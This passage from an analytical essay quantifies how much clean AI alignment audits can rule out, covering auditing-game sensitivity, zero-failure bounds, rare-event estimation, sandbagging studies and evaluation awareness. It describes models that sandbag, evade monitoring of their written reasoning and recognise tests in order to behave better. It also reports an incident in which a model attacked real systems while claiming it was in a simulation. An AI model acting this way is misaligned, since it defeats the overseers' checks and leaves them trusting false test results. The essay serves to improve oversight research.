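| Auditor | Caught | Mean sensitivity | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance of misalignment after a clean result, at the mean | Same, at the 5th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human with automated auditor | 3 of 3 | 80% | 47% to 99% | 2.3% | 5.8% |
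| Automated auditor alone | 1 of 3 | 40% | 10% to 75% | 6.6% | 9.5% |

For a single clean result, the mean of the distribution is the right number to use, as long as our uncertainty about the audit is independent of our uncertainty about the model. The chance that a misaligned model passes is 1 − *s*, so its average over the distribution is one minus the mean. The spread is still worth reporting because it shows how far the next few games could move the estimate, which here is a long way. With only three models per auditor, the ranges overlap, and we can't tell from the data how much the human added.

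The false alarm rate is no better known than the sensitivity. Bowman flagged neither of the two benign models, which under a uniform prior gives a mean false alarm rate of 25% and a 95th percentile of 63%. Raising the assumed false alarm rate from 5% to 25% increases the 2.3% in the table to 2.9%, and raising it to 63% increases the figure to 5.7%. So the false alarm rate matters less than sensitivity here, unless the false alarm rate is very high.

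### Why four teams are not four trials

If we treat the four teams that investigated Marks and colleagues' model as four trials, three successes give a mean sensitivity of 67% and a 5th percentile of 34%. This assumes the teams' results are independent, but all four teams examined the same model with the same planted objective. If that objective was easy to find, it was easy for all of them. A developer needs to know how likely an audit is to catch the problem in the next misaligned model, and the game provides roughly one observation of that, however many teams take part.

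The team that failed also had less access to the model, so the pooled rate of 75% combines audits done with the weights and training data and one done without them, and doesn't describe either kind. The game is better evidence that access matters, but only one team failed, and that team may just have been unlucky.

Statisticians often allow for this kind of clustering with an effective sample size. If *n* audits examine the same model and their outcomes have correlation ρ, they carry about as much information as

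$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent audits. With ρ = 0, four teams count as four. With ρ = 0.5, which is only an illustration, they count as 1.6, and with ρ = 1 they count as one.

The same correction applies to AuditBench. Its 16 runs on each of 56 models come to 896 runs per tool, but at ρ = 0.5 they would carry only as much information as about 105 independent runs. The results look strongly clustered. Using ordinary chat, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. The 56 models also share 14 behaviours and one base model, so even 105 may be too high.

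The saboteur test has less of this problem because its three detections were on different models. But all three models came from the same starting model and were made in much the same way, and one person judged them all, so the 5th percentile for sensitivity should be lower than 47%.

### From planted to natural misalignment

The estimates so far measure how well an audit catches planted problems, but a developer wants to know how well it would catch problems that nobody planted. Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when they use a test on a new group of patients. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains that a test developed where a disease is common will typically have lower sensitivity where the disease is rare. Three of the five models in the saboteur test and all of those in AuditBench were misaligned.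 The share is presumably much smaller among models that reach a pre-release audit.

One reason for the effect is that severe disease is easier to detect than mild disease. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* discusses a laboratory test of police experts who judge whether someone has taken drugs. The experts did worse on people who had taken a low dose, but the study highlighted its results for doses three and six times the usual prescription. Similarly, an overt saboteur is easier for an audit to detect than a subtle one.

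Sensitivity (*s*) and the false alarm rate (*f*) can both shift from group to group. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, call this a bias only if the shifts alter the likelihood ratios and hence the probability of disease after the test. For a clean audit, the relevant ratio is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). When *f* is already 5%, even reducing it to zero would offset a drop in sensitivity only from 80% to about 79%. Practically any loss of sensitivity on natural misalignment would therefore make a clean result less reassuring.

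Planted problems are probably easier to find, because training a model on a narrow set of examples can leave traces that have little to do with the behaviour itself. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small language models, including bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks still varied widely in how easy they were to detect from the models' internal activations.

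More realistic training often made detection harder. Interpretability tools usually had more trouble finding a quirk when the researchers mixed it into the data for the model's original post-training instead of adding it afterwards. They had even more trouble when the model had learned the quirk by imitating another quirky model. A tool that describes activations in words identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these imitators, against 41.1% in the models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest this is because the imitators never saw the oddly written training data that makes the quirk detectable in the other models. They also expect quirks from earlier stages of training to be harder to detect. However, their models were tiny by current standards, and they didn't test an auditor who can talk to the model, as Bowman could.

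Planted problems can also be unusually easy to uncover by asking the model about them. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in their March summary that the AuditBench models that had learned from documents confessed on about half of the test prompts before they were trained not to confess. A model that developed a bad habit during ordinary training might have no description of that habit to confess.

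Other differences work in the opposite direction. Planting a problem can damage a model, and the damage can hide what the investigators are looking for. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a model that had learned to answer a car-buying question with only yes or no, even when asked for reasons. They retrained models of this kind with a gentler method, and the models whose general ability recovered most also became easier to read with one interpretability tool.

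But undamaged models aren't always easier to audit. Wang and colleagues also planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in medical models and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. The tools detected more of the race bias in models that kept more medical knowledge, but less of the gender bias in models that kept more of their chat ability. These correlations may not reflect an effect of the damage itself.

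The erratic behaviour in the saboteur test also made the model harder to audit than a well-behaved release candidate would be. In AuditBench, the investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with a limited budget, while a real audit could use a stronger agent and several people. Training a model to deny its misbehaviour may also make it more secretive than a naturally misaligned model.

Medical evidence is also inconclusive. Spectrum problems are common enough that researchers check for them, but they sometimes find little effect. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled studies of a tuberculosis test, some of which had recruited people not suspected of having the disease. Excluding those studies gave a sensitivity of 80% and didn't materially change the overall results, although only five studies remained and the 95% interval ran from 59% to 92%.

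### Widening the estimate

The simplest way to allow for all this is to discount the data. Count each planted model as a fraction *w* of a natural one, so that the distribution becomes Beta(1 + *wk*, 1 + *w*(*n* − *k*)). For the human auditor's three out of three, again with the 10% prior and 5% false alarm rate:

| Weight on each planted model | Mean sensitivity | 5th percentile | Chance of misalignment after a clean result, at the mean | Same, at the 5th percentile |
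| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 47% | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| 1/2 | 71% | 30% | 3.2% | 7.6% |
| 1/3 | 67% | 22% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 10% |

Nobody has data for choosing *w*, so the weights are illustrative. A discount also pulls every estimate towards the 50% mean of the uniform prior. For the automated auditor's result of one out of three, a weight of one half raises the mean from 40% to 43%. Someone who believes that natural misalignment is harder to find than planted misalignment therefore can't express that belief with a discount alone.

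A hierarchical model can express it. Let each kind of planted problem *j* have its own sensitivity, and suppose that these sensitivities vary around a common average. If investigators catch $k_j$ of $n_j$ models with problem *j*, then

$$k_j \sim \text{Binomial}(n_j, s_j), \qquad \log\frac{s_j}{1-s_j} \sim \text{Normal}(\mu, \tau^2)$$

Here μ is the average log-odds of detection, and τ measures how much detection varies between kinds of problem. The model treats natural misalignment as another kind of problem, with average log-odds μ + δ, where δ is the difference due to nobody having planted it. If τ is large, as AuditBench's results suggest, the estimate for a new kind of problem stays uncertain even when we know μ precisely. The binomial part assumes independent audits, so repeated runs on the same AI model would need another level in the hierarchy.

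More auditing games would help estimate μ and τ, but they can't measure δ because every problem in them is planted. An assessor has to choose a range for δ by judgment. Suppose the odds of catching planted problems are 4 to 1, which is 80% sensitivity, and the odds for natural ones are equally likely to be four times as high or a quarter as high. Sensitivity to natural problems is then either 94% or 50%, so the average miss rate is 28% instead of 20%, and the chance of misalignment after a clean result rises from 2.3% to 3.2%. The risk rises even though the assessor took no view on whether natural misalignment is easier or harder to find, because the higher odds add only 14 percentage points to sensitivity while the lower odds subtract 30.

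Cases of naturally arising misalignment that are discovered later could provide some evidence about δ. Developers could review every such case, including Anthropic's security incidents, and ask whether the pre-release audit had a fair chance of catching it. The resulting count would also be biased, because it would leave out misalignment that nobody ever discovered.

### The case for using the numbers anyway

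An assessor who leaves sensitivity out of a risk model because it is so uncertain is usually, in effect, assuming that it is 100%. Even the zero-weight row in the table above, which ignores the auditing game completely, gives a more cautious estimate.

Medical researchers sometimes have to accept the same compromise. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues note in *Revisiting the place of diagnostic case-control studies* that experts don't recommend estimating a test's accuracy from confirmed cases and separately recruited healthy people, except at a very early stage. They used this design anyway to evaluate hearing tests for children starting school, because the condition was so rare. Auditing games use the same design, and developers have even less choice because they don't have a collection of frontier models that they know to be naturally misaligned.

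Bad results also carry over more easily than good ones. If an automated auditor's summary misses two saboteurs that weren't trying to evade it, we should expect it to do no better against one that is. That is reason enough not to rely on the summary alone, whatever the value of δ. A good result would carry over too if researchers could show that their planted problem was harder to find than any natural one. The LessWrong post *Three types of model organism* calls models built for this purpose "worst-case" organisms, and the overt saboteurs were nearly the opposite. The discussion under the post makes clear that researchers need a good reason, not just hope, to think the planted problem is harder to find.

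I would be more careful about using these games to rank tools, because rankings may not be safer to rely on than absolute rates. In AuditBench, tools that helped on the easier models often hurt on the harder ones. Szablewski and colleagues found that which training methods were easier or harder to detect depended on the quirk and the base model.

A developer can at least use the calculation to decide what to test next. To raise the 5th percentile from 47% to 80%, auditors would have to catch 13 saboteurs out of 13. Building that many is feasible, since Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 model organisms. But if all 13 were built with the same recipe as Anthropic's first three, the developer would mostly learn about that recipe. A better set would vary the planted problem and the training method, include models that learned the behaviour by imitation, and have enough benign models to measure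 false alarms.

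## What a clean test record can rule out

Auditing games estimate sensitivity experimentally. We can also calculate it from the amount of testing if we assume that a model misbehaves at a particular rate. A developer whose tests found no misbehavior can use this calculation to put an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves. Developers also use clean results to argue that a model lacks some dangerous ability, but that argument needs a different calculation.

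### The zero-failures bound

Suppose a model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of test transcripts, and that what happens in one transcript doesn't affect the others. Each transcript is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that all *n* are clean is

$$P(\text{no failures}) = (1-p)^n$$

This is the miss probability for a model with failure rate *p*. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set the miss probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

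$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, the test would have turned up at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Strictly, this doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/*n*, because that would require a prior. (A uniform prior gives almost exactly the same limit.)

The automated audit in Anthropic's saboteur test produced about 2,100 transcripts. If a behaviour never appeared in an audit of that size, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 0.14%, or about 1,400 cases per million uses.

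However, those transcripts came from only 700 or so starting instructions, about three transcripts for each. If a model always behaves the same way given the same instruction, the true sample size is 700 and the bound rises to 0.43%, or about 4,300 cases per million. The right figure is probably somewhere in between. With a correlation of 0.5 between transcripts that share an instruction (an illustrative value), the effective sample size is 1,050 and the bound is 0.29%. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes an Anthropic audit with the same problem. Its 2,300 sessions came from about 1,150 scenario descriptions, so its bound could be anywhere from 0.13% to 0.26%.

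The table shows how likely an audit is to miss a behaviour completely.

| True failure rate | Chance of a miss, 2,100 independent transcripts | Chance of a miss, 700 | Expected cases per million uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | Almost 0% | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 81% | 93% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 1 |

The sample size matters most for a behaviour that occurs about once in a thousand transcripts. If the behaviour occurs once in 10,000, the audit would probably miss it either way, yet a model used a million times a day would produce about a hundred cases daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million independent clean transcripts. Whether that is necessary depends on the behaviour. A developer might tolerate 1,400 cases of flattery per million uses, but not 1,400 attempts to disable a safety monitor.

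The calculation also assumes that the auditor would recognise every failure. If the auditor would recognise only a fraction *q* of them, the bound becomes 3/(*qn*), so an auditor who would miss half of all failures can claim a bound no tighter than 0.29% from 2,100 apparently clean transcripts.

### When real use differs from the test

The bound applies to the mix of situations in the test. Suppose that only one kind of situation triggers the behaviour, and that it makes up a share *a* of the test transcripts and a share *b* of real use. A clean test contains about *an* relevant transcripts, so the bound on the failure rate within that situation is 3/(*an*). The bound for real use as a whole is therefore

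$$p_{\text{use}} \lesssim \frac{b}{a} \times \frac{3}{n}$$

For example, a model might misbehave only in very long sessions, which might make up 1% of the 2,100 transcripts but 10% of real use. The bound would then be ten times as high, about 1.4%. If the audit contained no long sessions, *a* would be zero and there would be no bound. The ratio can also lower the bound, because auditors deliberately build situations that tempt a model, and these may be rare in real use.

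Anthropic applies similar reasoning to the failures its audits do find. An alarming transcript should change our view of deployment more if a similar setup could plausibly arise there and if the model behaves the same way outside an audit. If the model recognises the test, the formula no longer applies, because the failure rate then differs between the test and real use even when the situations match.

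Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that rewording a question could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, even when the rewording was not an attempt to trick the model. A developer may therefore think a test covered a situation when it covered only one wording of it.

### Measuring rare failures with fewer samples

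A model can also give different answers to the same question. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small open models that their developers had trained to refuse such requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave one answer to each, choosing the most likely word at every step. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

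An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could add up in samples this large. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of questions at least once even if the model never gave a harmful answer. Even so, a single clean answer is weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They made an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, drew answers from that version, and corrected for how much more likely it was to give each answer. If *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and *k* is the number of answers, the estimate is

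$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{model}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version once in ten. Drawing 500 answers from the real model would usually produce no harmful ones, while drawing 500 from the unsafe version would produce about 50. If each of those counts as about a thousandth of a case, because the real model is about a thousand times less likely to give a harmful answer, the estimate is 0.05/500, or the correct one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about this size from 500 samples, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary testing.

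Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extended the idea to events as rare as one in a billion. They retrain a copy of the model to make the event more likely, using a training signal that needs no examples of it. They tested the method on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples per estimate from GPT-2 (a very small model from 2019) gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, so most estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. A clean run of 128 ordinary samples would have given an upper bound of 2.3%, more than 200,000 times too high.

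If the altered model rarely produces some of the ways a failure can happen, most importance sampling runs will leave them out and give an estimate that is too low. Yang and colleagues designed their training to limit this problem, but the larger of their two models had only about 2.6 billion parameters, and they chose events that were easy to verify. Sabotage by a frontier model is much harder to define and recognise. The developer also needs to know which behaviour to look for before the method can estimate how rare it is.

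### Forecasting from near misses

Developers can also extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test query is to produce a bad behaviour instead of just recording whether it did. The more queries there are, the riskier the worst of them is likely to be. Let *Q*(*n*) be the risk level that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a power law:

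$$-\log Q(n) \approx C n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest test queries.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behaviour and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the power law, it falls by another third each time the number of queries increases tenfold, reaching about 1.2 at a million queries. The riskiest query in a million would then have about a 6.5% chance of producing the behaviour, but a developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly not have seen it.

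Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 queries about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, and varied the instructions that set its role. On questions where none of the tested instructions made the misaligned answer more likely than not, their forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points. A simpler statistical method was off by 18 points, so most of the error remained.

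The validation covered deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million. The method also assumes that test and real queries come from the same source, so it doesn't account for situations the test left out. A model that misbehaves only when it sees one particular signal might not produce any near misses to extrapolate from.

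### Estimating risk without a failing input

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory, argues in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* for a method that doesn't require finding an input that causes a failure. A model has far too many possible inputs to search them all. Developers can hire people to look for dangerous inputs and then train the model to handle them safely, but the most dangerous inputs may be too rare to find. A deceptive model might also behave well whenever it suspects it is in training.

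Even a very good deceiver should occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity. Its chance of doing something catastrophic in testing would be tiny, but higher than a benign model's. The centre expects the difference to be large, because catastrophic actions are too complicated for a model to stumble into by accident. A rough estimate of this probability could therefore distinguish the two models, even if both would pass billions of tests.

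To make the estimate, the centre proposes starting with a statistical description of the inputs testers might try and working out how that description changes from layer to layer of the network. A second network would detect catastrophic actions, and the final step would give the probability that this detector raises an alarm. For example, suppose an alarm requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of an alarm is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

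The independence assumption is a serious weakness. If a model decides to cause harm, that decision could activate all 20 features together, and the probability could be as high as 1%. The method is meant to find deliberate harm, so it would need to detect that connection. The centre acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to build a suitable catastrophe detector, and that its methods had not outperformed importance sampling in experiments. For now, this research doesn't provide a figure that an assessor could put into a risk model.

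### When tests find no dangerous ability

Tests for a dangerous ability are meant to measure what a model can do at its best. A single success on a hard hacking exercise shows that the model can do it, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the test didn't bring it out.

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) offer a simple model of this problem that places all dangerous abilities on a single scale and supposes that developers have tests for each level. The estimate of how dangerous a system is, *ŷ*, is the highest level that any test detects. They assume that tests never detect an ability the system doesn't have, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

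Let *y*ₜ be the system's true level and *r*(*u*) the rate at which tests detect an ability at level *u*. In a very thin slice of the scale with width d*u*, the chance of detection is *r*(*u*)d*u*. For the estimate to be no higher than *y*, tests must miss the system's ability in every slice between *y* and *y*ₜ. Multiplying the chances of all those misses gives

$$F(y) = P(\hat{y} \le y) = \exp\left(-\int_y^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

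This is the continuous version of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, with slices of the danger scale instead of transcripts.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any system above a certain threshold, and a new system is two units above it. If the tests' sensitivity is *r* = 0.5 per unit, the probability that they miss the crossing is exp(−0.5 × 2), or 37%. Reducing this to 5% would require tests three times as sensitive. With the original tests, the probability would be that low only if the system were six units above the threshold.

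Bova and colleagues measure two kinds of error over time. The first is bias, which is the average estimate minus the true level. When *r* is constant and the scale starts at zero,

$$E[\hat{y}] - y_t = -\frac{1-e^{-r y_t}}{r}$$

which approaches −1/*r* as the system becomes more capable. (The paper describes the bias as positive, but its own definition makes it negative.) With *r* = 0.5, the average estimate ends up two units too low. By the time it reaches the threshold, the system is already about two units past it.

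The other error is lag, the delay between danger crossing a threshold and tests detecting it. In an example from Bova and colleagues, danger increases by one unit per time step on a scale that ends at 10, and the threshold is at level 5. They compare tests that are equally sensitive at every level with tests whose sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because the developer ran out of money to build harder ones.

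| Detection rate | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag, if detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 at every level | Almost 0% | 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 steps |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 steps |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 40% | 1.27 steps |

With the less sensitive tests, neglecting the higher levels reduces the average lag from 1.5 steps to 1.27. The average falls only because it excludes crossings that the tests miss, and they now miss many that they would have detected late. A developer who reports the lag should therefore also report the chance of missing the crossing altogether.

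Bova and colleagues don't estimate *r* for any real set of tests. They looked at evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, and concluded that the results were hard to fit into their model. Real evaluations can produce false alarms, and dangerous abilities don't all fit on one scale. The formula also treats each slice as a new chance to detect the ability, so it will overstate the chance of detection if many tests fail for the same reason.

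### Why sandbagging weakens the capability argument

Sandbagging is one such reason, and it is worse than an ordinary flaw in the tests because it specifically affects misaligned systems. An honest system tries its best, so a low score is some evidence that it lacks the ability. A misaligned system can fail on purpose to look harmless, which lowers *r* for that system at whatever levels it chooses to hide. If *r* falls to zero between the threshold and the true level, the chance of a miss is 100% and a low score no longer gives an upper bound on the system's capability.

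In an illustrative example, 10% of the systems that are two units above the threshold sandbag. If *r* is 1.5 for the honest systems and 0.1 for the sandbaggers, the tests miss 5% of the honest systems and 82% of the sandbaggers. Overall, they miss 12.7% of the systems, and about 65% of those missed are sandbaggers. A dangerous system that passes the tests is therefore much more likely to be hiding its abilities than a dangerous system that hasn't been tested.

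Doubling the number of tests, so that both rates double, would reduce the overall miss probability to 6.9%. But 97% of the missed systems would then be sandbaggers, because the extra tests catch nearly all the remaining honest systems and relatively few sandbaggers. A risk model that used a single average *r* would greatly underestimate the miss rate for the misaligned systems. It would also be wrong to multiply the probability that a system is misaligned by the probability that it has a dangerous ability as if the two were independent, because a low score is weaker evidence of inability when the system is misaligned.

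### Who caught the sandbaggers

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the non-profit FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well investigators could detect this kind of underperformance. One team built five models, and another tried to identify which were sandbagging. Two of the models deliberately underperformed, one on many kinds of task and the other only on hacking exercises. The remaining three performed as well as they could, although the first team had given two of them odd habits to make them look suspicious.

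In the first round, the investigators had 160 person-hours but couldn't train the models. They correctly classified only the narrow sandbagger. They gave all three benign models more than a 90% chance of sandbagging and the broad sandbagger only 25%, and reported that the broad sandbagger was the only model they were confident should be deployed. The researchers think the investigators probably exaggerated their confidence because of the game's scoring rules.

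The investigators had relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. They also had a tool that looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activations. It correctly gave high readings for the broad sandbagger but raised false alarms when models used double negatives, one of the odd habits. The investigators didn't trust it enough to change their minds. They had done better in an easier practice game, where they caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms.

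In the second round, the investigators had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They trained each model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test problem, then checked whether its score on the whole test improved. The broad sandbagger's score rose so much that the investigators correctly identified it. They also correctly cleared one benign model. But they changed their minds about the narrow sandbagger, because training it on other kinds of task hadn't raised its score and they ran out of time to try the hacking exercises. They classified two of the five models correctly.

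After the game, the researchers trained the narrow sandbagger on one successful hacking exercise, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. It had been hiding only about 13 points of ability, so the increase was a poor measure of its sandbagging. Across the tests on which either model had sandbagged, one correct demonstration recovered all of the hidden ability.

The same training sometimes improved benign models too. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, so the investigators remained suspicious of it. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, but that was easy to explain because their opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration.

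### Recovering ability without finding the sandbagger

These false alarms matter less if the developer only wants to know how capable a model is. The developer can train every model on correct demonstrations before measuring its abilities, without deciding which were sandbagging. In Bova and colleagues' terms, this would raise *r* for the sandbaggers towards its value for honest systems. The researchers who ran the game recommend this training for the near term. It is also an option for a developer like OpenAI, which thinks it would probably fail to catch Astra sandbagging covertly.

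The training has to cover the right task. Practice on one kind of problem transferred well for the broad sandbagger but hardly at all for the narrow one. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked in some earlier studies, recovered nothing here. For open-ended work such as safety research, developers may not have a correct solution to train on. They could reward good results instead, but a model that always does badly would never produce one. A model could also perform well when it recognises that it is in training and underperform elsewhere.

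It is also unclear how closely these models resemble natural sandbaggers. The researchers trained them to underperform unless a password was present, so their abilities may be easier to recover than those of a model protecting a goal. But a natural sandbagger might have to work out in writing when and how to fail, and a monitor could catch it doing so.

A risk model should therefore include a separate probability that a sandbagger resists the training. In the illustrative example, if the training worked on nine sandbaggers out of ten and gave them the same *r* as honest systems, the overall miss probability would fall from 12.7% to 5.7%. About 14% of the missed systems would be hiding their abilities, compared with 65% before. The one-in-ten failure rate is the number that most needs evidence, and results from two password-locked models aren't enough to estimate it.

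## When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it writes this down. A misaligned model that recognises a test has a chance to pass it by hiding abilities or intentions that would otherwise make it fail. A test's sensitivity therefore depends on whether the model recognises it.

### Two sensitivities in one check

Write *a* for the chance that a misaligned model recognises the test. Write $s_U$ for the sensitivity when the model is unaware and $s_A$ for the sensitivity when it is aware. The overall sensitivity is the average of the two, weighted by how often each case occurs:

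$$s = (1-a)\,s_U + a\,s_A$$

The model's awareness of being tested is a hidden variable. It affects the result, but an assessor can't tell from a clean transcript whether the model was unaware of the test or recognised it and behaved well for that reason.

Suppose the check catches 80% of misaligned models that don't recognise it and 10% of those that do. The table applies these rates to the earlier example, which has a 10% prior and a 5% false alarm rate. All these numbers are illustrative.

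| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Sensitivity | Chance of misalignment after a clean result | Share of missed models that recognised the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 3.8% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 6.0% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 8.2% | 95% |
| 1 | 10% | 9.5% | 100% |

Sensitivity falls by seven points for every ten-point rise in awareness. As with sensitivity, an assessor who is unsure of *a* can use its average value for a single clean result. The last column gives the share of passing misaligned models that recognised the test. When only one misaligned model in five recognises the test, those models make up more than half of the misaligned models that pass.

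The other unknown, $s_A$, matters just as much when awareness is common. If the check caught half of the aware models, perhaps because it also examined their internal activations, sensitivity at *a* = 0.8 would be 56% instead of 24%, and the chance of misalignment after a clean result would be 4.9%.

A model can have a low $s_A$ without scheming. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. Anthropic suspected that recognising the test reminded the model of its ethical principles, and that it wasn't trying to fool anyone. A model that remembers its principles mainly during tests will still behave worse in real use than its test results suggest.

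### Recognising one scenario or all of them

"The model is aware 80% of the time" can mean two very different things. Suppose an audit has 100 runs, and a misaligned model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it is unaware that it is being tested and never when it is aware.

Suppose a misaligned model has an independent 80% chance of recognising each of 100 test scenarios, and misbehaves in 10% of those it doesn't recognise and none of those it does. It then misbehaves in 2% of runs on average, and the chance that the audit observes no misbehaviour is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If instead 80% of misaligned models recognise every scenario and the other 20% recognise none, the audit misses all of the first group and almost none of the second, so the miss rate is about 80%. More runs would lower the miss rate in the first case but couldn't bring it below 80% in the second.

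Real models are probably somewhere in between. An unusual scenario may fool a model that recognises most of the others as tests, but a flaw that all the scenarios share, such as the same implausible company name, could reveal that they are all tests. Assessors should therefore report how much awareness varies between scenarios as well as its average.

The same reasoning changes the limit that a clean record puts on the rate of misbehaviour. If the model recognised 80% of the 2,100 transcripts in Anthropic's saboteur test, only 420 would tell us anything about its unguarded behaviour, and the 95% upper bound would rise from 0.14% to 0.71%. (This assumes that the 420 are otherwise typical, which may not be true.)

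### Counting what the model writes

The easiest way to estimate *a* is to count the runs in which the model writes that it is in a test. Sonnet 4.5 did this about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier Claude models. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a forum post, reports that a later model, Meta's Muse Spark, had the highest rate of stated awareness that Apollo Research had seen. Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning situations built to tempt a model into misbehaving.

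But a model can recognise a test without writing it down, and the count then understates *a*, possibly by a lot. According to the same post, researchers who examined the internals of Anthropic's Mythos found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no trace in its reasoning. Suppose a model states its awareness in 20% of runs. If it always writes down what it recognises, *a* is 0.2 and the sensitivity in the example is 66%. If it writes this down only one time in four, the same 20% means that *a* is 0.8 and the sensitivity is 24%.

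This also makes trends hard to interpret. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that, in some tests, the newer model was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. The increase in signs suggests that awareness has risen, but the better evasion is a reason to trust the written signs less. If a later model showed fewer signs, we wouldn't know whether it recognised fewer tests or had stopped mentioning them.

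Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, study metagaming, which is broader than recognising a test. A model metagames when it reasons about how it will be graded or monitored, and it can do this without concluding that it is in a test. Counting only explicit remarks about tests would therefore miss much of this reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that researchers still have a chance to study metagaming directly in current models.

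A model's stated awareness of a test can be wrong as well as incomplete. In the most serious of Anthropic's security incidents, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic at first took these statements as evidence of what the model believed, and now thinks that was a mistake. When its researchers showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to separate instances of Mythos 5, those instances were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Making this clearer in the original transcript didn't meaningfully change what the model did until the evidence was unambiguous. So "this is a test" may be a conclusion that lets the model carry on with its task, and a count of such statements can include runs in which the model had good reason to conclude that the system was real.

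### Asking models to spot tests

Researchers can instead show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes an early study of this kind by Needham and colleagues (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. The transcripts were split evenly between tests and real use, and also between chat and agentic work, in which the model uses tools. The researchers asked nine models to classify each transcript, using five wordings of the question.

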